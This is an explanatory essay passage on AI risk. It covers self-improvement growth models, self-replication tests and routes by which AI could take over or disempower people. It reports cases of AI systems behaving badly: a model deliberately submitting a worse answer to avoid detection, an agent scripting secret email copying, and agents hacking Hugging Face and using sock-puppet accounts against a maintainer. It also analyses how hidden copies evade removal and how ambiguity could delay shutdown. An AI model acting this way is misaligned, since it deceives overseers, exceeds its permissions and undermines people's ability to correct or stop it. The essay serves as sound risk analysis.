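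Several observations would help to settle this. A model that sought reward for its own sake should have no particular aim once it was sure that nobody would grade the result. Højmark and colleagues contrast this with a model that pleases graders to serve another aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. That model would stop pleasing graders when they could no longer affect its other aim, which might then become visible. An ordinary habit should also fade in most settings after developers stop rewarding it, while a model with a stable goal might learn only where it is likely to be caught.

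It would also be informative to see a model make a real sacrifice for a goal of its own. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic in which a Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid detection, but it did so to get away with cheating on that task. A model that accepted a bad result now to protect an aim it would pursue in later tasks would come much closer to what MIRI fears.

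Behaviour alone can be misleading evidence of a system's goals. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent lost its working context and then wrote scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that what looks like spying was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

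Researchers therefore need to know what happened in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. The summer's inquiry excluded the question about training, which OpenAI investigated by itself. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is good evidence that the agents learned these tendencies, but it doesn't show whether they learned a collection of tricks or a general aim that the tricks served.

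MIRI's argument depends on systems having objectives that outlast their current task. In the incident, unexpectedly, notes kept a project going without any agent needing a goal that lasted longer than its own run. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and activity fell, but later agents found the board again and took up some of its methods.

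## Could capability or copies grow exponentially?

The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, nearly all running on one model. They were dangerous partly because the model was good at hacking and partly because there were so many of them. People who warn of exponential growth often conflate growth in capability with growth in the number of copies. AI systems might become more capable ever faster, because capable systems help to build better ones. They might also multiply, because a model is a set of files that anyone with suitable computers can copy. Making a thousand copies of a weak chess program allows it to play a thousand games at once, but doesn't improve its play.

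I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion concerns growth in capability. Researchers now call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The number of copies could grow through autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up and maintains working copies of itself without human help. A shortage of good research ideas would slow self-improvement but wouldn't prevent a model from being copied. A company that secures its model's weights makes copying harder, but its own research can still speed up.

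### A simple equation for self-improvement

Let I stand for the capability of the best AI systems and t for time in years. A simple model of self-improvement is

dI/dt = cI^r.

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly that speed depends on current capability. If r is 0, better AI doesn't help research, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress.

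Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, cI^(r−1). When r is below 1, this rate falls as I rises, so capability keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. When r is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising. If I starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r)),

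and for r = 1 it is e^(ct). With r above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)c), and I becomes infinite at that moment. With c = 1 per year, the three cases look like this:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

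Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last entry only shows that the equation must stop applying before that point. An intelligence explosion requires r to stay above 1 long enough to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sceptics can accept that r is above 1 today and still expect it to fall.

An r just above 1 makes little difference at first. After two years, r = 0.9 gives 6.2, r = 1 gives 7.4 and r = 1.1 gives 9.3. Growth would become infinite after ten years with r = 1.1 and never with r = 0.9, but it would be hard to tell the two apart from two years of noisy measurements.

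The equation also needs a unit for I, and there is no natural one. If I is the length of the tasks an AI can finish, going from one hour to two and then to four is exponential growth. If I is a score that rises by five points whenever the task length doubles, the same progress is linear. So a claim that AI capability "is growing exponentially" means little without a stated measure. Growth to infinity by a fixed date would show up on both scales.

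### What sets the exponent

Good's argument gives a reason to expect r to be above zero, since a better designer should design faster, but it doesn't establish how far above. Two things could keep r low.

One obstacle to explosive growth is that AI research takes computing power and time as well as intelligence, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Suppose doubling the researchers' ability would double the speed of progress if they had unlimited computers, but raises it only by a factor of √2 with a fixed number of computers. Then r, the exponent relating capability to the speed of progress, is 0.5 rather than 1. The other obstacle is that problems get harder as people solve the easy ones. If each doubling of capability means the next gain of the same size takes 1.4 times as much work, r falls by about another 0.5. Together, these two modest obstacles bring r down to roughly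 zero, and AI that helps with research produces steady progress with no explosion.

Tasks that AI can't do create a similar limit. If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its staff use AI agents, predicts that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also mentions computing power as a limit that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

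In practice c isn't constant either, because companies keep buying more computers and hiring more people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to invest about $205 billion in AI this year. If c doubles every year, capability soon roughly doubles every year too, even with r = 0. A smooth exponential trend is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself. Progress that speeds up more than the extra spending can explain would be better evidence.

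### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). The paper disputes the claim that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed humans. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and he thinks Good, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers provided little. Chalmers, for example, relied on the premise that a system's ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to its own intelligence, which comes close to assuming that r is at least 1.

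Much of Thorstad's argument is that ideas are becoming harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that chips face physical limits.

He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Over several decades, computing power grew exponentially while performance at chess, Go and weather forecasting improved closer to linearly. Each doubling of an AI's computing power would therefore add a fixed amount of ability, so the AI would need ever larger increases in computing power to keep improving at the same rate.

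The chip example supports both sides. Research became far harder, yet chips kept improving exponentially for decades because companies employed more researchers. Harder problems slow progress unless research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Human researchers take decades to train, but a company can add AI researchers as fast as it can find computers for them. Thorstad's critics can therefore accept his evidence about human research and still expect a different result once AI does the work.

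His evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of how much better a program has become at chess, and the right measure of ability to take over the world is even less clear.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, estimated how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A result above 1 means that better software speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, because the same computers can run more or cleverer AI researchers. Their best guess was about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6.

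That range includes both an explosion and a gradual slowdown. Even the best guess, 1.2, implies fairly gentle acceleration, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 89% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together would take about eight more years. An explosion that finished within months would require a higher number or a much shorter first doubling.

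The estimate also has to account for the limited computing power available for experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used about ten years of data from four AI companies to study whether researchers can make up for this shortage. One version of their model suggested that they can, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing computers. Another, which included the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, suggested that they can't. Both versions fit this small set of data, so it doesn't show which is right.

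Thorstad is right that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion to be likely, and it is fair of him to ask for evidence. But several of his objections are about how long accelerating growth can last. Growth that accelerated for two years before a chip shortage slowed it might not count as a singularity in his sense, but it could still leave people with systems they don't know how to control.

### Trends in what AI can do

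The best-known evidence of exponential growth is METR's measure of task length. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can do has been doubling every four to seven months.

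Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. An AI that can do one-hour tasks today would manage tasks of about 11 hours in two years at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one. The panel's finding covers only certain software tasks, but *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes AI's "task complexity" as doubling and omits that restriction.

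The panel also reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Such scores show rapid progress but not the shape of the growth curve, because every such test ends at 100%. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one index with no upper limit. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own version of this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

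The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb for converting these points into task lengths. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length doubles about every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, about every 3.7 months. OpenAI's figure implies slightly faster growth than Epoch's, but they cover different models and periods, and the difference is too small to amount to an explosion.

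Naam himself thinks the benchmark trends are badly misleading about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's tasks, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The task lengths derived from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI, measured on staff tasks, grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

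OpenAI's November data suggest a similar length. Agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Extrapolating from these figures with the kind of curve METR fits to its benchmark gives an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes. So an agent that finishes half of its three-hour tasks may still fail one in five of its 15-minute tasks.

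Naam's estimates of growth are less reliable than his estimates of the present level. Researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably assign harder and less clearly defined ones as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Naam adjusts for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, but nobody outside the companies can check how much the mix of tasks has changed. Benchmark tasks stay the same, but they leave out most of what makes real work messy.

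OpenAI has also published how well its models predict unseen text before any post-training, a measure that depends less on anyone's choice of tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the results changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. He reads this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text. Either way, post-training made models much more useful during the years when the results were flat, so this measure can miss rapid progress in what people care about.

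### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

People have to look inside the companies to judge self-improvement more directly. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a CSET workshop about automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two opposite readings of what is happening at these companies. Some observers think full automation is on its way and could bring a rapid acceleration. Others see AI as one more useful tool in a long line of research software. Both groups expect AI to write more and more code, so the amount of code it writes doesn't help decide which view is right.

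OpenAI has published the most. Its September report describes how total agent work overtook human work in the research organisation over the summer, reaching 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), examined how often agents succeed unaided. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the main results:

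| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Done without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

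The improvement since March is large, though OpenAI warns that changes in the tasks its staff hand over may account for some of it. The unevenness across tasks matters more for the growth equation. If an agent handles most of the monitoring but a quarter of some of the coding, people soon spend their time on the remaining work, which limits the overall pace.

People still seem to make most of the decisions about what to try. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. Some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

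OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, a typical respondent thinks 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 people without them. That is a big effect for a tool that barely existed two years ago. But it would not make progress 1.67 times as fast, because the extra work still has to share the same computers. The estimate also rests on opinions about a hypothetical choice.

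Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of Google's working code, but humans still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to an agent grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

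DeepMind also tracks an index built from 92 tests. It rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. This increase of about 30% wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out acceleration, because a few months of noisy scores could easily hide a real effect of this size. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

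Its own leaders have described things differently. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at the time of the release that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo* adds that he credited self-improvement for the faster pace of releases.

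Google released more models in the weeks between the report and the interview, so things may have changed. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to sound confident, because Alphabet had recently lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day after investors objected to its AI spending. The report contains measurements and the published interview doesn't, so the report is the better guide to the period it covers, but Kavukcuoglu could still be right about November.

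The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. According to Naam, METR investigated the company this autumn and estimated that its internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but left open how much came from AI. Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations because Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

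Even if METR is right, a rise to 1.9 times the earlier speed would be consistent with either a very good tool or the beginning of an explosion. In an explosion, the speed would keep rising because each new system adds to it. If the index kept climbing at 1.9 times the old rate for years, AI would have made one large contribution to research, but task lengths would still grow exponentially at most. Stronger evidence of an explosion would be a rise from 1.9 to 3 and then 6 times the old rate without a matching increase in spending.

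Smaller tests suggest that much ordinary research work is still beyond AI models. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" automate Epoch (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch does research about AI rather than building it, so the result is better evidence about judgement and presentation than about training models.

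### How quickly copies could multiply

Growth in the number of copies is easier to calculate than growth in capability. If 1,000 copies of an AI system double every month, there are 1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000 after ten months. But if people find and remove 60% of the copies after each doubling, the population is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every month, and only about 107 are left after ten months. The population grows only if people remove less than 50% after each doubling. At 40% removal, there would be about 6,200 copies after ten months.

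This is also how epidemics work, and it means that defenders don't need to catch every copy. But the average removal rate can mislead them, because some copies may hide better than others. Suppose that 50 of the original 1,000 hide so well that people remove only 10% of them each month. The total falls for the first two months, which looks like success. But the well-hidden group grows by a factor of 1.8 a month, and after ten months it numbers almost 18,000, while the other 950 have dwindled to about 100.

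Hardware also limits the number of copies. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 27 billion to a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the largest needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A million or so independent copies would need more than 13 million such chips. The smallest model would fit on a single chip, but it is far less capable.

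The cost of computing also limits the number of copies. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a copy of the large model costs about $19,000 a month, and 1,024,000 copies cost about $19 billion a month. For the number of copies to keep doubling every month, each one has to earn roughly twice what it costs to run. A thousand copies might earn that much through online work or fraud, but a million would compete with one another and with legitimate agents that can do the same jobs openly. Falling computing prices raise this limit but don't remove it.

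These figures count copies of the weights. One copy can run many agents at once, so the number of agents can be much larger. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. People would have started nearly all of them on purpose.

Deliberate growth of this kind is already very fast. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the work agents do for each OpenAI researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day. That is a doubling about every six weeks. The growth happened because the company paid for it, and it will slow when the company no longer wants to. An AI could multiply much more easily by being popular with its developer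 than by surviving on stolen computers.

### Tests of autonomous replication

In November 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. In its scenario, people lose control of a model's weights because a developer releases them, somebody steals them or the model itself gets them out. Agents running on those weights then earn money, obtain computers and start more agents, while authorities try to shut them down. METR consulted experts on several of these steps and found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. It thought the proceeds of even a small share of existing online fraud could pay for a lot of computing power, and that competent agents could hide most of their machines.

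This argument concerned what sufficiently capable agents could do, and no model of that time could do all of it. It also left open how much harm the agents would cause. Criminals can already run downloaded models on their own computers, so a population of rogue agents would have to be large or unusually capable to make things much worse. METR's scenario is most worrying if the agents have lasting goals, and there is still little evidence of such goals.

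Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a month later that two models anyone can download had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They put each model in an agent scaffold and told it to copy itself. Meta's Llama model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. In a larger study in 2025, 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

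The test conditions made copying itself much easier for the model than surviving in the outside world would be. Its files were already accessible on the computer where it was running, and it made the copy on that same computer. It didn't have to get past serious security, pay for anything or keep the copy running while people tried to remove it. The study showed that language models can manage the technical steps of copying themselves, but not that they can spread.

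RepliBench, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests more of the abilities an AI would need to spread. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers and obtain poorly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving quickly.

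RepliBench counted a task as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about a 52% chance of passing. Outside a test, a failed attempt may alert somebody, so nine failures and one success could be a very bad result for the agent. The agent also has to complete the stages in sequence. With a 50% chance at each of four stages and no second try, it gets through all of them about 6% of the time.

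Later models did better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that two leading models succeeded on more than 60% of the institute's replication tests. The institute still thought these models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. All of these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try without being told, and a model with no reason to replicate won't do so even if it easily could.

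Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests come a little closer to that question. They count self-replication only when a model puts a complete, working replica on another machine without supervision, which is stricter than the Fudan criterion. They also include a scenario in which the model is short of resources and under persistent threat of termination, and look for behaviour aimed at survival. The threat gives a model a reason to copy itself without a direct order. But recent models have learned to recognise staged situations like this, so if a model didn't copy itself, the result would be hard to interpret.

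*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* called the evidence on replication "speculative" because the only two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. Their disagreement isn't surprising, because the result depends heavily on whether a test includes security, money and somebody trying to stop the copies.

Obtaining the weights is one of the hardest steps in self-replication, and it is already done for any model that the public can download. Seven of the thirteen models in Liu and colleagues' report can be downloaded. Mantell and Stewart estimate that today's best downloadable models are six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, downloadable models would match a closed model's ability to replicate about half a year later, and no company could recall their weights.

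In the 2026 incident, by contrast, the agents never copied the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers even while the agents were inside Hugging Face's network. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged those computers.

That option depended on knowing that something was wrong. OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the intrusion began. In that time, a population that doubles every month grows by about 20%, which defenders could probably cope with. One that doubles every day would be 256 times as large and might be running on computers nobody had thought to check.

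## Could AI systems overpower human institutions?

Even a million hidden copies of an AI system would not be in charge of anything, because governments have armies and courts, and people own the power stations and chip factories that the copies would need. Christiano addressed how such copies could gain control in his second Hinton Lecture, on 10 November 2026, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists as "Staying in control of self-improving AI". He described a fast and hostile takeover, while other researchers think people could lose power slowly to AI systems that never break a law.

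### Christiano's fast route

Christiano said that if AI keeps improving as it has since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems in four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). They would outperform the best people at every task, think much faster and pursue their goals relentlessly. He had told BetaKit and other media in October that there was a real chance of reaching a dangerous point much sooner, and that within six to 18 months people might find it very hard to defeat AI systems that fought them openly.

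80,000 Hours lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI is expected to have an advantage. In a takeover, hacking would give an AI access to computers and money, persuasion would give it human helpers, and robots and weapons would stop people from taking the computers back. The AI could begin by commandeering machines that people had already built. It might not have to use a weapon. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI takeover for many years, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that an AI could threaten mutual destruction and offer technology to countries that cooperated with it.

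Current evidence that AI systems could overpower human institutions is strongest for hacking, since AI agents have already broken into companies, and weakest for physical force. The weak evidence on physical force is a serious gap, because a government that lost its files to hacking could still use its soldiers.

Part of Christiano's answer is that an AI wouldn't face a united opponent. He said it could "recruit human allies" or exploit conflicts between people (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument from history in a 2020 essay on the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies. The case shows that a small group with better technology can defeat a far larger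 society, but smallpox also helped Cortés, and the Aztecs already had many enemies when he arrived.

An AI agent has already tried to manipulate a person in this way, on a small scale. In the British test where Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and encountered the person who maintained the project. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent set up a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the change was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Egan (2026) notes in *Godfather of AI* that the agent did this unprompted. But the agent was pressuring only one programmer, a much smaller task than dividing a government.

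Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In extracts from the interview published by Mowshowitz, he calls it quite likely that people would be unable to control their AI systems at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion. He puts the risk of losing control in the coming year at roughly 10%, but would put it significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

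### Why switching it off might be hard

The obvious objection is that people can unplug computers. Large AI data centres are easy to find because some use as much electricity as a city. Governments have also shut down larger systems, as in January 2011, when Egypt's government cut nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days during an uprising.

Christiano worries mainly about whether people would agree to a shutdown. He said someone on the street wouldn't know whether AI was causing the trouble or a government or technology company was abusing AI. An official who orders a shutdown needs technicians, judges and perhaps soldiers to cooperate, and some of them might suspect a power grab. That suspicion would be reasonable, since Egypt's government was trying to stay in power when it ordered its shutdown. An AI could add to the confusion without inventing much.

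The other difficulty is cost. BetaKit reports Christiano's point that it is also risky to stop using AI while other companies and countries carry on. A government that compares expected harms should shut the systems down when

pL > C,

where p is the probability that a takeover is under way, L is the harm it would do and C is the cost of the shutdown. If L is 100 times C, the government should act once p exceeds 1%. If hospitals, banks and the electricity grid come to rely on the same systems and C rises tenfold, it should wait until p exceeds 10%. An AI that keeps the evidence ambiguous enough to hold p at 5% would have been switched off before that change, but not after it.

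Russell's off-switch game was about giving a machine a reason to accept shutdown, but a practical switch also has to work on a machine that doesn't accept it. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he says people can't simply unplug a clever AI. He wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or delete when it copies itself. That would help with future models, but many models without such a code can already be downloaded.

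Unplugging an AI works well when it runs on one company's computers and few people depend on it. It works less well as copies spread and people rely on it more, so whoever has to decide has less time than the ease of pulling a plug suggests.

### "AI 2027" step by step

"AI 2027" is the best-known attempt to tell such a story in full. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose models have numbered names. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and the table shows the one in which the company keeps racing.

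| Step | Date in the scenario | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster | Early 2026 | Much more computing power |
| 2. China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | Poor security at OpenBrain |
| 3. Agent-3 codes better than any human | March 2027 | Step 1 and new training methods |
| 4. Agent-4 outdoes human AI researchers, and hides that it has its own goals | September 2027 | Step 3 and a failure of alignment |
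| 5. Staff find warning signs, but a committee votes to continue | October 2027 | Step 4, and the fear of China that follows from step 2 |
| 6. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals, and officials come to trust Agent-5 | Late 2027 | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7. AI-run factories mass-produce robots and weapons | 2028–2029 | Step 6 and an arms race |
| 8. The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, and present it as a peace deal | 2029 | Step 7, and a Chinese AI that is misaligned too |
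| 9. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | Mid-2030 | Steps 7 and 8 |

In this scenario, AI overpowers hardly anybody until the last step. Agent-5 gains its position by giving good advice, and people build the robot factories because they are afraid of one another. Of Christiano's four advantages, persuasion matters most here.

The table also shows that the AI takeover depends on the committee's vote, which comes before Agent-5, the robots and the deal with China's AI. In the other ending, the committee slows down. It cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside experts, catches the AI lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a handful of officials and executives end up with enormous power. The models are the same in both endings up to the vote, so in this scenario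 a capable, misaligned AI is evidently not enough by itself to take over.

The later steps also need more than one thing to go wrong. There would be no joint successor if the Chinese AI were loyal to its government, or if the two AIs couldn't trust each other. Even that may not save anyone, because an American AI with a large lead might not need a deal. But because the story depends on several failures, it is far less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, as is true of any detailed scenario.

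The scenario's dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for superhuman AI was already 2028 when it came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo went back to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline after METR reported this autumn on how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Mowshowitz thinks people have changed their forecasts too much in response to that report, and says they should also be prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029.

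In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025, while the best real models reached about 75%. At that pace, Agent-3 would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027.

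Since then, actual progress seems to have caught up somewhat with the scenario, in which AI makes research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about three times as fast a year later. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was rising at 1.9 times its old rate, which falls between the two, though the index doesn't measure quite the same thing. So I think the early forecasts were good, if somewhat fast. But they concern coding, money and computing power, and their accuracy is little evidence of whether officials would hand their decisions to Agent-5.

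### The slow route

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors described how people could lose control of their institutions without any malicious actor. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because those institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, each institution can run well while responding less to what people want.

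The shift of work from people to AI systems may have begun. Infobae reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. He said AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year ago. In an older interview with Patel, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he expected groups of people to keep competing economically and militarily, but with AI systems doing more and more of the work because it would be less and less worth people's time. A company or country that insisted on using people would lose to one that used AI systems.

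Culture would change because AI systems would write more of what people read, and many people would spend their time with artificial companions. Ideas could then spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they are good for human readers. To show how the state could change, Kulveit and his co-authors point to countries that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one with automated police and soldiers would have even less. The changes in the economy, culture and the state would also reinforce each other. Companies that employ nobody could still lobby the government, and people who might object would get their information from AI systems.

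Chin and colleagues note that the paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the economy might grow twentyfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 10%, leaving them twice as rich but with a tenth of the influence. Many people might vote for that. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer get what they need, and the worry is that by then they would have nothing left to bargain with.

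Norway is a good counterexample to the comparison with oil. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. Pensioners also have plenty of political power in most democracies, even though they don't work. These cases suggest that people can keep their rights when the state no longer needs their work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country, and pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Nobody has seen a state that could do without nearly all of its people, so the evidence on either side comes from much milder cases.

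The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people, which Chin and colleagues summarise:

- Domination means that AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- Incapacitation means that they undermine people's power to get desirable things.
- Disenfranchisement means that they play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

Christiano's scenario mostly involves domination. The slow route mostly involves disenfranchisement, followed by incapacitation if people's share of resources falls far enough. "AI 2027" moves from disenfranchisement to domination, since Agent-5 is effectively setting policy long before Consensus-1 attacks anyone. The distinction is useful because defences against domination, such as better security and off switches, don't help when a parliament has got used to approving whatever its AI recommends.

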